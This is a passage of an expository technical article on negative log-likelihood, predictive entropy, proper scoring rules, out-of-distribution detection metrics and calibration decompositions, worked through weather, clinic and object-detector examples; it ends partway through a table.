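# Negative log-likelihood and predictive entropy under noise and out-of-distribution inputs

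## Probability forecasts, noise and unfamiliar inputs

A probabilistic classifier takes an input, such as an image or a set of measurements, and assigns a probability to every label on a fixed list. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the label that occurred, averaged over many cases, and lower is better. Predictive entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over the labels, and researchers can compute it without knowing the right answer. They use NLL to train and compare models, and they often read high entropy as a warning that a particular forecast deserves little trust. Both uses get harder when the labels contain mistakes, when the inputs are damaged, or when the inputs resemble nothing in the training data.

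### From logits to probabilities

A neural network for classification ends in K real numbers, one per label, which practitioners call logits. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for label $k$, and the resulting list $q$ is the model's predictive distribution for that input. $q$ depends only on the differences between logits, since adding the same constant to all of them does not change it. The model's best guess is the label with the largest probability, and accuracy is the share of cases in which that guess is right. The only thing about $q$ that affects accuracy is therefore which entry is largest.

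Suppose a classifier has to forecast tomorrow's weather from tonight's readings, with the labels dry, rain and snow. On evenings with one particular set of readings, the next day turns out dry with probability 0.7, rainy with probability 0.2 and snowy with probability 0.1. Three models receive those readings:

| Model | Logits (dry, rain, snow) | Predictive distribution | Predictive entropy (nats) |
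|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 1.946, 0.693, 0 | 0.700, 0.200, 0.100 | 0.802 |
| Sharp | 3.892, 1.386, 0 | 0.907, 0.074, 0.019 | 0.355 |
| Flat | 0.973, 0.347, 0 | 0.523, 0.279, 0.198 | 1.016 |

All three models pick "dry", so all three are right on 70% of such evenings. But the sharp model's probability for "dry" is too high, at 0.907, and the flat model's is too low. A single outcome isn't enough to show which model is best calibrated. If the day turns out dry, the sharp model has the best NLL of the three (0.097 nats, against 0.357 for the matched model and 0.648 for the flat one). If it snows, the sharp model has the worst (3.989, against 2.303 and 1.621). Averaged over many evenings, the matched model scores best, because NLL is strictly proper, meaning that the true probabilities give a lower expected NLL than any other forecast.

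The sharp model's logits are twice the matched model's, and the flat model's are half. Dividing every logit by the same positive number $T$ is called temperature scaling. It cannot change which logit is largest, so *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) calls it accuracy-preserving. Practitioners choose $T$ after training to maximize the likelihood of held-out data, as in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021). The method is useful because modern deep classifiers often resemble the sharp model, with good guesses but probabilities that are too extreme.

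### The entropy of a distribution

The last column of the table holds the Shannon entropy of each predictive distribution. For any distribution $p$ over K labels,

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

with the convention that a label of probability zero contributes nothing. For the true label probabilities in the weather example,

$$H(0.7, 0.2, 0.1) = 0.7 \times 0.357 + 0.2 \times 1.609 + 0.1 \times 2.303 = 0.802 \text{ nats.}$$

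Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms and in bits when it is calculated with logarithms to base 2, so 0.802 nats is the same as 1.157 bits. Entropy is zero when one label has probability 1 and highest, at $\ln K$, when all K labels are equally likely. With three labels the maximum is 1.099 nats, so 0.802 is fairly high. "Dry" is the most likely label, but the forecast is still quite uncertain. Any change that moves the probabilities closer together raises the entropy.

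This example involves two different entropies. The entropy of the true label probabilities measures how uncertain the weather is given the readings. Predictive entropy is calculated only from the model's forecast distribution. The two are equal for the matched model. The sharp model's predictive entropy is 0.355 nats, less than half the true entropy, and this error cannot be detected from the forecast alone.

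Researchers also divide uncertainty by source, into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty about the label would remain even with unlimited training data. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, describe it as the inherent ambiguity in the output for a given input. All 0.802 nats in the weather example are aleatoric, as long as the forecaster has only those readings. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, and more data could reduce it. A forecaster with records of only five such evenings would have a lot of epistemic uncertainty, because five evenings are too few to tell whether the chance of snow is 0.1 or 0.3.

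### Noise and shift

People use "noise" and "out-of-distribution" loosely, for situations that call for different measurements. For scoring, these situations differ in whether the model's list of labels includes a correct one.

Label noise occurs when the input is correct but the recorded label is wrong, as when it rained and the observer wrote down "snow". NLL compares the forecast with the recorded label, so the score partly reflects the observer's mistakes. Label noise differs from ordinary chance. In the example, rain follows the readings on one such evening in five, so a correct record of rain is not noise. The two can look alike in a dataset, where both appear as similar inputs with different labels.

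Corrupted inputs are the reverse case. The label is right, but blur, static or a faulty sensor has degraded the input. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so an evaluator who blurs a labelled photograph can keep its label. Ovadia and colleagues distorted standard image test sets in 16 ways at five strengths each, which let them score the models on all 80 versions against the original labels. But heavy corruption destroys information, and past some point even an ideal forecaster would have to spread its probability more widely, although the label stays the same.

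Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the correct label within the known classes. Ovadia and colleagues count corruption as one form of it, as does *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025). Corruption is still worth treating separately, because many covariate shifts don't degrade the input. Li and colleagues' examples include medical images from a different hospital's machines, speech in a different accent, typed text in place of handwriting, and cartoons in place of photographs. A cartoon cat may be clear to a person but difficult for a model whose training data contained no cartoons. NLL can still be computed as usual once someone labels the cartoon.

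A new-class input belongs to none of the classes a classifier can predict, such as a picture of an airplane given to a classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog". Li and colleagues call this semantic shift, and note that the model "has no hope of reaching a correct label". NLL is useless for comparing classifiers on such inputs. A list of classes without "airplane" in effect gives airplanes probability zero, and $-\ln 0$ is infinite, so every cat-and-dog classifier would get the same infinite score. Researchers further divide new-class inputs into near and far, according to how much the new class resembles the old ones. For the cat-and-dog classifier, a wolf would be near and an airplane far. Outliers are a separate category, since an outlier may be a rare but genuine draw from the training distribution, such as a hairless cat.

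Evaluations therefore tend to use different measures depending on whether an input's correct label is among the model's classes. When it was, Ovadia and colleagues used accuracy, NLL and the Brier score (a squared-error alternative to NLL). For data from outside those classes, they used measures that need no label, chiefly predictive entropy and the largest predicted probability. For example, they trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, and recorded the distribution of predictive entropy.

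This split applies to evaluation, where someone has prepared the labels. In deployment, a blurred or shifted input still has a correct label, but it may arrive late or never, and people then use entropy for those inputs too.

### Grading a detector: AUROC and FPR@95

An evaluator who mixes images of house numbers with images of animals and vehicles knows which dataset each image came from, which is enough to measure how well entropy detects the house numbers. The usual set-up, as Li and colleagues describe it, gives each input a score and compares the score with a threshold to decide whether the input is out-of-distribution (OOD). A stricter threshold catches more OOD inputs but also rejects more in-distribution ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off over all thresholds. The area under the curve, AUROC, is the probability that a random OOD input gets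 a higher score than a random in-distribution input, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

A small example compares 20 ordinary evenings from the weather classifier's own climate with four foreign evenings that preceded a sandstorm, for which the classifier has no label. Of the ordinary evenings, 16 have a predictive entropy of 0.1 nats, three have 0.5, and one, the evening from the running example, has 0.802 under the matched model. The foreign evenings have entropies of 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. Those at 0.3 and 0.4 each have higher entropy than 16 ordinary evenings, the one at 0.7 has higher entropy than 19, and the one at 1.0 has higher entropy than all 20. The foreign evening therefore has the higher entropy in 71 of the 80 possible pairs of one foreign and one ordinary evening, which gives an AUROC of 0.89.

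FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. ("FPR" stands for false positive rate; "familiar" is the positive class here, though some authors reverse the roles.) To accept 19 of the 20 ordinary evenings, the detector has to accept everything up to 0.5 nats. Two of the four sandstorm evenings also pass, so FPR@95 is 50%, even though the AUROC is 0.89. The one ordinary evening it rejects is the evening from the running example, where the forecast was exactly right and the weather was hard to predict.

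Neither number depends on how common foreign inputs are, though their frequency matters a lot in practice. If one input in a thousand is foreign, a threshold that rejects 5% of familiar inputs will produce about 50 false alarms for every foreign input, however high the AUROC.

### Origins

Claude Shannon introduced entropy in 1948 in his mathematical theory of communication. He wanted a measure of uncertainty that varies continuously with the probabilities, grows with the number of equally likely outcomes, and gives the same total when a choice is split into successive steps. Only the formula above, up to a constant factor, meets these requirements. The scores came from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that existing verification schemes encouraged "hedging", in which forecasters state something other than what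 they believe to get a better score. His alternative adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcome, and runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible. Ten actual rain forecasts in his paper scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the logarithmic score, which is NLL for a single case, to a 1952 article by the statistician I. J. Good. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the general idea of propriety at least as far back as Good's article and links the logarithmic score to Shannon's entropy.

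Deep learning adopted NLL more or less by default, since minimising it over the training data is the same as maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a statistical model. NLL later became more prominent as a measure of the quality of a network's probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) includes a training run in which the network began to overfit with respect to NLL; temperature scaling then lowered the NLL and raised the entropy of the predictions. The paper also derives a link between the two quantities. The temperature-scaled softmax has the highest entropy of all the ways to assign label probabilities for which the expected logit, summed over the data, equals the sum of the logits of the true labels.

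Researchers also began using entropy to detect OOD inputs. Li and colleagues trace the softmax baseline for this task, which uses only the largest probability, to Hendrycks and Gimpel in 2016, and list predictive entropy among the popular alternatives that followed. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues reported both NLL and entropy in a benchmark covering images, text and online advertising data.

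## Negative log-likelihood as a strictly proper scoring rule

In symbols, a forecast $q$ scores $-\ln q_y$ when label $y$ occurs, and the NLL on a test set of $n$ cases is

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln q^{(i)}_{y_i}$$

The negative log-likelihood is 0 when the right label has probability 1 and 0.693 nats when it has probability one half, and every further halving adds another 0.693 nats. Some authors, including Gneiting and Raftery, drop the minus sign and maximise the result, treating scores as rewards. Waghmare and Ziegel treat scores as penalties, which is now the more common convention.

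### Entropy plus divergence

The score on any one test set reflects the luck of the outcomes as well as the quality of the forecasts. The expected score removes the luck. Suppose that labels really occur with probabilities $p$ and a model forecasts $q$. Adding and subtracting $\ln p_k$ inside the sum gives

$$-\sum_k p_k \ln q_k = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k + \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k} = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q).$$

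$H(p)$ is the Shannon entropy of the true label probabilities, and no forecaster can reduce it. $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra expected NLL that a forecaster pays for saying $q$ when the truth is $p$. Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules*, call the entropy term the Bayes risk, which they treat as purely aleatoric, and the divergence the excess risk, which they link to epistemic uncertainty. (The next section splits the expected score differently, into calibration and refinement.)

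Honest forecasting is optimal if the divergence can never be negative. The proof needs only the inequality $\ln x \le x - 1$, which is an equality only at $x = 1$. Setting $x = q_k/p_k$,

$$-D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{q_k}{p_k} \le \sum_k p_k\left(\frac{q_k}{p_k} - 1\right) = \sum_k q_k - \sum_k p_k = 0.$$

Labels with $p_k = 0$ drop out of the first sum, which only strengthens the inequality. The divergence is zero only if $q_k = p_k$ for every label, so no other forecast ties with the true probabilities and NLL is strictly proper. A score that is merely proper also gives the true probabilities the best expected value, but other forecasts can tie with them.

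In the weather example, where the true probabilities are 0.7 for dry, 0.2 for rain and 0.1 for snow, three forecasters compare as follows:

| Forecast (dry, rain, snow) | Accuracy | Expected NLL | Excess over the truth | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 70% | 0.802 | 0 | 0.460 |
| Overconfident: 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 | 70% | 1.190 | 0.39 | 0.565 |
| Uniform: 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 33% | 1.099 | 0.30 | 0.667 |

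The true forecast and the overconfident one have the same accuracy because both give "dry" the highest probability. The uniform forecaster guesses at random and is right only a third of the time, but has a lower average NLL than the overconfident forecaster. The overconfident forecaster's NLL is about 1.06 nats lower than the uniform forecaster's on a dry evening, but 2.41 nats higher on a rainy one and 3.51 nats higher on a snowy one. Rainy and snowy evenings are common enough for these losses to outweigh the gains.

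Swapping the two distributions changes the divergence, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If the truth were (0.96, 0.03, 0.01) and the forecast (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), the excess would be 0.22 nats instead of 0.39.

Many reasonable-looking scores are not proper. Gneiting and Raftery discuss one example, the linear score, which rewards a forecaster with the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. In the weather example, the true forecast scores 0.54 on average, the overconfident one 0.68, and a forecast that tomorrow will certainly be dry 0.70. The linear score therefore rewards exaggeration. NLL does not, but propriety only rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. Machete (2012) points out in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* that an honest forecaster can still be wrong. A network trained with a proper score can be wrong too.

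The result also holds for models that condition on inputs. Waghmare and Ziegel state the general version, that a strictly proper score averaged over inputs and labels is lowest only for a model that gives the correct label distribution for essentially every input. Training on NLL therefore targets the correct distribution, but whether a particular network learns it depends on its data, architecture and optimiser.

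### Where proper scores come from

The proof above relied on a fact about logarithms, but many other scores are strictly proper too. A theorem that Gneiting and Raftery credit to McCarthy and Savage describes all of them, for a fixed list of labels and with a mild condition on infinite penalties. Take any convex function $G$ of the probabilities, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Write $G'_k(q)$ for its slope at $q$ in the direction of label $k$. Then the penalty

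$$S(q, k) = -G(q) - G'_k(q) + \sum_j q_j\, G'_j(q)$$

is a proper score, and every proper score has this form. It is strictly proper exactly when $G$ is strictly convex, that is, when its graph has no straight stretches.

This has a geometric explanation. Issuing the forecast $q$ amounts to choosing the plane that touches the graph of $G$ at $q$. The average penalty under the true probabilities $p$ is minus the height of that plane at $p$. Because $G$ is convex, its graph never dips below a plane that touches it, so the height at $p$ is at most $G(p)$. The forecast $q = p$ reaches this maximum. Any other forecast gives a lower plane at $p$, and the difference in height is the excess penalty.

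If $G$ is the negative entropy, $G(q) = \sum_k q_k \ln q_k$, its slopes are $\ln q_k + 1$, the formula reduces to $-\ln q_k$, and the shortfall is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Choosing $G(q) = \sum_k q_k^2 - 1$ gives the Brier score, and the shortfall is the squared distance $\sum_k (q_k - p_k)^2$. Accuracy also fits the theorem, with $G$ equal to the largest probability. This $G$ is convex but linear in places, so accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, which is why the overconfident forecaster could score as well on it as one who reported the true probabilities.

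### Locality and the Brier score

NLL depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the label that occurred. Suppose the day turns out dry. The forecasts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3, 0) both score 0.357 nats, although only the second rules out snow. Their Brier scores differ, at 0.14 and 0.18, because the Brier score also depends on how the forecaster divided the remaining 0.3.

A score is local if it depends only on the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. Gneiting and Raftery report a 1979 result by José Bernardo that, under regularity conditions, every proper local score is the logarithmic score, up to a constant factor and a term that does not depend on the forecast. Waghmare and Ziegel give a short proof for continuous outcomes, and a similar argument works for a finite set of labels. Let $s(q_k)$ be the score when label $k$ occurs and the forecast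 gave it probability $q_k$. If the forecast equals the true distribution $p$, moving a small amount of probability from label $j$ to label $k$ changes the expected score in proportion to $p_k s'(p_k) - p_j s'(p_j)$. If the score is proper, this difference must be zero for every pair of labels and every true distribution. With three or more labels, $u\,s'(u)$ must then be the same constant for all probabilities $u$, so $s(u) = -a \ln u + b$. With only two labels the argument fails, because each probability determines the other and every score is therefore local.

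Bernardo argued that a score for judging a scientist's final conclusions should be local, meaning that only the probability near the true value should count. Gneiting and Raftery call this debatable and note that atmospheric scientists have argued for scores that are sensitive to distance. If the correct temperature is 21 degrees, a forecast concentrated on 22 seems better than one concentrated on 35, but a local score gives both the same result if they assigned 21 the same tiny probability. The case for locality is stronger for unordered labels such as dog, truck and frog, because there is no obvious way to say which labels are near each other.

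In the table, the Brier score ranks the overconfident forecaster (0.565) ahead of the uniform one (0.667), while NLL ranks the uniform one ahead. Both scores are strictly proper and rank the true forecast first, so the uniform forecaster's advantage over the overconfident one here comes from NLL in particular, not from strict propriety.

### The cost of a confident miss

The Brier score of a single case is at most 2, but NLL has no upper limit. Suppose a forecaster matches the true probabilities on 99 of our weather evenings and averages the expected 0.802 nats. On the hundredth evening, a software fault puts the logit of the label that occurs 50 below the top logit. That case has an NLL of 50 nats and raises the average over all 100 evenings to 1.294, worse than the uniform forecaster's. The average Brier score rises only from 0.460 to 0.475. If a forecaster gives a probability of exactly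 zero to an outcome that occurs, the average NLL is infinite no matter how good the other forecasts were.

This severity is arguably justified. A logit gap of 50 corresponds to a probability of about one in $5 \times 10^{21}$, so a single occurrence is ample evidence that the forecaster is flawed. Critics have objected to the infinite penalty for a zero, and Machete replies that Laplace's rule of succession (a classical recipe for estimating probabilities from counts) also discourages giving zero to anything possible. Gneiting and Raftery note that the score can be interpreted in terms of gambling returns. A gambler who spreads all of their money over the labels in proportion to $q$ keeps the share $q_y$, multiplied by the odds. Leaving aside the odds, each round therefore lowers the logarithm of the gambler's wealth by the NLL, and a gambler who bets nothing on the winning label loses everything.

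The main objection to the logarithmic score is that a single observation can dominate the average. Waghmare and Ziegel observe that the score penalises a forecast harshly whenever its density at the observation is too low, however close the forecast was overall. An average of 1.294 could therefore come from a forecaster who is slightly wrong every evening or from one who was badly wrong once. One mistyped label can have the same effect as a bad forecast.

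Capping the penalty makes the score improper. Suppose an evaluator caps it at 4.605 nats, the penalty for a probability of 0.01, and the true probabilities are 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005. An honest forecast then receives an average penalty of 0.056 nats, while claiming certainty about the first label receives only 0.046. The honest forecast already receives the maximum penalty when either of the other labels occurs, so lowering their probabilities to zero adds no further penalty. It seems better to leave the score uncapped and report how the penalties are distributed across cases, or to report the Brier score alongside it.

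### Continuous outcomes

When the outcome is a number, such as a temperature or a position, a model forecasts a density (probability per unit of length), and NLL is minus the logarithm of the density at the observed value. For a Gaussian forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$-\ln q(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The logarithmic term penalizes a wide stated spread, and the squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$ penalizes errors that are large relative to that spread. With $\sigma = 0.1$, an error of 0.1 scores $-1.38 + 0.5 = -0.88$ nats, and an error of 1 scores $-1.38 + 50 = 48.6$ nats.

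Negative log-likelihood can be negative for a continuous forecast because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. A score of zero therefore has no special meaning. For example, a Gaussian with $\sigma = 0.1$ has a density of almost 4 at its peak. The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative for the same reason. Fishkov and colleagues use the standard expression for the entropy of a Gaussian, $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e\sigma^2)$, which gives $-0.88$ for $\sigma = 0.1$. A correct forecast with this spread has the same value as its average score.

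The value also depends on the units. If the numbers above are in metres, converting them to centimetres divides every density by 100 and adds $\ln 100 = 4.605$ to every score, so $-0.88$ becomes 3.72 for the same forecast. Differences between models don't change, because every score gains the same constant. But a continuous NLL reported without units, or a comparison between datasets on different scales, means very little.

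NLL for densities has no lower limit, and Gneiting and Raftery describe how people exploited this at the 2005 Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge, a forecasting competition. If the data can take only certain values, such as temperatures rounded to a tenth of a degree, a forecaster can put an extremely narrow spike of density on each possible reading and get very good scores without knowing anything more about the weather. Evaluators can prevent this by scoring the probabilities of the actual readings instead of densities, or by using a score based on cumulative probabilities.

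The best-known score of that kind is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For each possible threshold, it takes the difference between the forecast probability of a value at or below the threshold and the outcome (1 if the observation is at or below it, 0 otherwise). It then squares these differences and integrates them over all thresholds. The CRPS has the same units as the observation and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number. For the Gaussian with $\sigma = 0.1$, increasing the error from 0.1 to 1 raises the CRPS from 0.060 to 0.944, while the negative log-likelihood rises much more steeply, from $-0.88$ to 48.6.

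### High-entropy boxes in object detection

In theory, training with any strictly proper score leads to the true distribution, given enough data and a flexible enough model. *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors* (Harakeh and Waslander, 2021) describes a case where the choice of score mattered. An object detector draws a box around each object in an image. The probabilistic detectors of the time added a "variance network", which predicts a spread for the box coordinates as well as a best guess, and nearly all of them trained it with Gaussian NLL. Harakeh and Waslander found that the resulting distributions had high entropy whether or not the box was in the right place.

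They illustrated the likely cause with boxes from a detector called DETR. They sorted the boxes into accurate and inaccurate ones, gave them all the same artificial Gaussian, and varied its width over seven orders of magnitude. The variance with the best NLL was about a hundred times smaller for the accurate boxes than for the inaccurate ones, as it should be. Away from the best value, however, NLL rose much faster when the distribution was too narrow than when it was too wide. The Gaussian formula shows how lopsided this is. If errors really have standard deviation $s$ and the model states $\sigma$, the excess expected NLL is

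$$\ln\frac{\sigma}{s} + \frac{s^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

Predicting a spread ten times too narrow raises the expected NLL by 47.2 nats, compared with 1.8 nats for a spread ten times too wide. A network that can't yet distinguish its accurate boxes from its inaccurate ones therefore minimizes NLL by predicting a wide spread for both. For example, if nine boxes in ten are off by 1 pixel and the tenth by 20, the single spread with the lowest NLL is 6.4 pixels.

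Harakeh and Waslander tried the energy score instead, a generalisation of CRPS to several coordinates, which in the same illustration penalised overly wide distributions more than overly narrow ones. They trained three detectors with each of three losses and found that the energy score produced lower-entropy and better-calibrated distributions than NLL. They also attributed part of the problem to the detectors' ad hoc rules for choosing which boxes to learn from, which gave the variance networks too narrow a range of examples. These results don't contradict strict propriety, because the detectors were trained on limited data and, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out, proper scores share a target but have different biases on finite samples.

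Those detectors are now old, and the finding is best read as evidence about a training method. In more recent work on regression, though not on object detection, Fishkov and colleagues treat the logarithmic score as one option among several, along with CRPS, the quadratic score (the continuous counterpart of the Brier score) and squared error. In one test, they took Gaussian forecasts with different means and raised the variances from between 1 and 2 to between 2 and 3, leaving the means unchanged. The logarithmic measure of excess risk fell because it divides the squared differences between the means by the predicted variance. The squared-error measure did not change. If NLL training inflates variances, as it did in the detectors, a measure of disagreement based on the same score would presumably be too small.

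### From a lower score to better probabilities

Strict propriety guarantees only that the true distribution has the best expected score. When two models are compared, normally neither matches that distribution, so strict propriety alone doesn't show that the model with the lower NLL on a test set has better probabilities. People usually draw that conclusion, but it needs further premises, each of which can fail.

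One premise is that the test labels come from the distribution that matters. The entropy term varies from place to place, so the same forecast can score very well or very badly. In a desert town where the true probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the overconfident forecast (0.96, 0.03, 0.01) has an expected NLL of 0.121, while the perfect forecaster in our original town scores 0.802. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat scores as directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Meteorologists often try to correct for difficulty with a skill score, which rescales the average score so that a reference forecast (usually the local long-run frequencies) gets 0 and an ideal forecast gets 1. But these skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper.

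Having the same test set for both models isn't sufficient either if the models will be used elsewhere. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, gives a simulated example in which both the average and the spread of the outcome depend on a single input. Lindgren fitted three models to 20 points with inputs between 0 and 1, then tested them on 2,000 new points with inputs between $-0.5$ and 1.5. Lindgren's scores, converted to NLL, are:

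| Model | Mean NLL, fitting data | Mean NLL, test data |
|---|---|---|
| Constant mean and spread | 1.53 | 4.09 |
| Mean varies, constant spread | 1.51 | 3.33 |
| Mean and spread both vary | 1.39 | 1.67 |
| True model | 1.42 | 1.46 |

On the fitting data, the crudest model is only 0.14 nats behind the best fitted one. On the wider range the gap is 2.4 nats, and Lindgren notes that a few observations account for most of the crudest model's penalty. Models that score similarly on familiar inputs can therefore score very differently elsewhere. Mistakes in the recorded labels cause a related problem, because the best score then goes to whichever model best predicts the labels as recorded.

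In the fitting column, a model also scores better than the truth, 1.39 against 1.42, because it had adapted to chance variation in those 20 points. This is the usual reason for scoring models on data they weren't fitted to. But a fresh test set can also mislead if it is too small. Over ten evenings in the weather example, the overconfident forecaster gets a better NLL than the true one whenever at most one evening is wet, which happens about 15% of the time. The average gap between those two forecasters exceeds twice its standard error after about 31 evenings. Reaching that threshold takes about 1,500 evenings for the overconfident and uniform forecasters, whose expected gap is only 0.09 nats. These figures use the difference between the two scores on each evening, as Lindgren recommends, since some cases are hard for every model.

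The assumption people most often overlook is that NLL ranks imperfect forecasters as the user would. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, and the Brier column above gives one example. If we merge rain and snow into "wet", the truth is 0.7 dry and 0.3 wet, so forecasts of 0.9 dry and 0.5 dry are each off by 0.2. The 0.5 forecast has the better NLL (0.693 against 0.765), and the two tie on the Brier score. The 0.9 forecast has the better spherical score, which divides the probability of the outcome by the length of the whole forecast vector. All three scores are strictly proper. Machete proves that, with two labels, this pattern holds for any errors of equal size in opposite directions, as long as the truth is not 50–50 and both forecasts give each label some probability. If both forecasts are more uncertain than the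 truth, however, the sharper one has the better NLL.

Which errors matter depends on the decisions people base on the forecast. Someone who salts a road whenever the chance of frost exceeds 10% is hurt only by errors that put the forecast on the wrong side of 0.1. Gneiting and Raftery describe a result by Schervish that, under mild conditions, a proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of the losses at every possible threshold $c$. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. NLL weights them by $1/(c(1-c))$, so a threshold of 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.5. That suits people who must guard against unlikely disasters. Machete recommends the logarithmic score for forecasts of drought in Britain, where underestimating a rare event could leave water companies unprepared, but the spherical score for inflation, where exaggerating the chance of an extreme rise might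 start a panic.

Even so, NLL is a poor test of probabilities for very rare events. If a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance and a model says one in a billion, the model underestimates the risk by a factor of a thousand, but its expected NLL is only about six millionths of a nat worse than if it had given the true probability. The penalty is large when the disaster happens, but that is so rare that it barely affects the average. Waghmare and Ziegel report a similar general result for continuous outcomes, that under weak conditions on the score, a forecast can get the tail of the distribution wrong and still come arbitrarily close to the best expected score.

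## Calibration, refinement and irreducible uncertainty within the score

A classifier can have a high NLL because its probabilities don't match the observed frequencies, because it treats different cases as the same, or because the labels are hard for anyone to predict. The expected NLL is exactly the sum of these three contributions.

### Splitting one score into three

Suppose a clinic's model estimates the chance that a patient has an infection, and it gives 0.9 to every patient in some group. In fact 70% of the group are infected. Half of them have a fever and are infected with probability 0.9, while the other half have no fever and a probability of 0.5. The model receives each patient's temperature but ignores it. Its expected NLL is

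$$0.7 \times 0.1054 + 0.3 \times 2.3026 = 0.765 \text{ nats.}$$

If the clinic replaces 0.9 with the true group frequency, 0.7, the expected NLL falls by 0.154 nats to 0.611, and this difference is the loss due to miscalibration. If it then uses the temperature readings and forecasts 0.9 with fever and 0.5 without, the expected NLL falls by another 0.102 nats. This is the grouping loss, which comes from giving the same forecast to patients with different risks. The remaining 0.509 nats are the average entropy of the true probabilities (0.325 with fever, 0.693 without), and no forecaster with the same information can do better.

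The general version needs three distributions for each case. As before, $q$ is the forecast and $p$ the true label distribution given the input. Let $c$ be the distribution of labels among all cases that received the forecast $q$. For the label $y$ that occurs,

$$-\ln q_y = \ln\frac{c_y}{q_y} + \ln\frac{p_y}{c_y} - \ln p_y.$$

Averaging over labels and cases turns the last two terms into a divergence and an entropy. The first also becomes a divergence, because $q$ and $c$ are constant within a group and the group's labels follow $c$. The result is

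$$\mathbb{E}[-\ln q_y] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[D(c\,\|\,q)]}_{\text{miscalibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[D(p\,\|\,c)]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(p)]}_{\text{irreducible}}.$$

No term can be negative. The last two sum to the refinement error, which equals the average entropy of $c$. The first two sum to the excess over the true probabilities, which was written as a single divergence in the previous section and which *Beyond calibration* (2022) calls the epistemic loss.

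Meteorologists first worked out splits of this kind for the Brier score. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, credits DeGroot and Fienberg with a version for any proper score with two labels, and extends it to any finite number. Kull and Flach later separated grouping loss from the irreducible part, and *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) gives the formula. The same split works for any strictly proper score, using that score's own divergence and entropy, but the proportions change. For the clinic's model, miscalibration and grouping loss each contribute 0.08 to the Brier score of 0.50, and the remaining 0.34 is irreducible. Under NLL, miscalibration contributes 1.5 times as much as grouping loss.

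Bröcker instead decomposes the score into the entropy of the overall label frequencies, minus "resolution" (how far the group frequencies $c$ depart from the overall ones), plus "reliability" (the miscalibration term). Waghmare and Ziegel call these three terms uncertainty, discrimination ability and miscalibration. If the clinic's group is its whole population, the score is $0.611 - 0 + 0.154$, where resolution is zero because the model never varies its forecast.

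How much uncertainty is irreducible depends on the inputs. If a blood test could divide the patients without fever into equal halves with infection probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the lowest achievable NLL would drop from 0.509 to 0.325. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) adds a fourth term for the variation in true probabilities that the available features don't reveal, which would be 0.184 nats here. A high irreducible term may therefore be a reason to collect better measurements.

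### Calibration error and what it leaves out

A model is calibrated if, for every forecast it issues, the labels follow that forecast. In practice researchers often measure something weaker, the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into bins by confidence (the probability of the predicted label), then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions:

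$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total number of predictions. The clinic's model has an average confidence of 0.9 and is right 70% of the time, so its ECE is 0.2. The table compares it with three alternatives, all with 70% accuracy and the same irreducible uncertainty of 0.509 nats. The last column gives the NLL after temperature scaling, which is explained below.

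| Forecast (fever, no fever) | Expected NLL | Miscalibration | Grouping loss | ECE | NLL at best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.154 | 0.102 | 0.20 | 0.611 |
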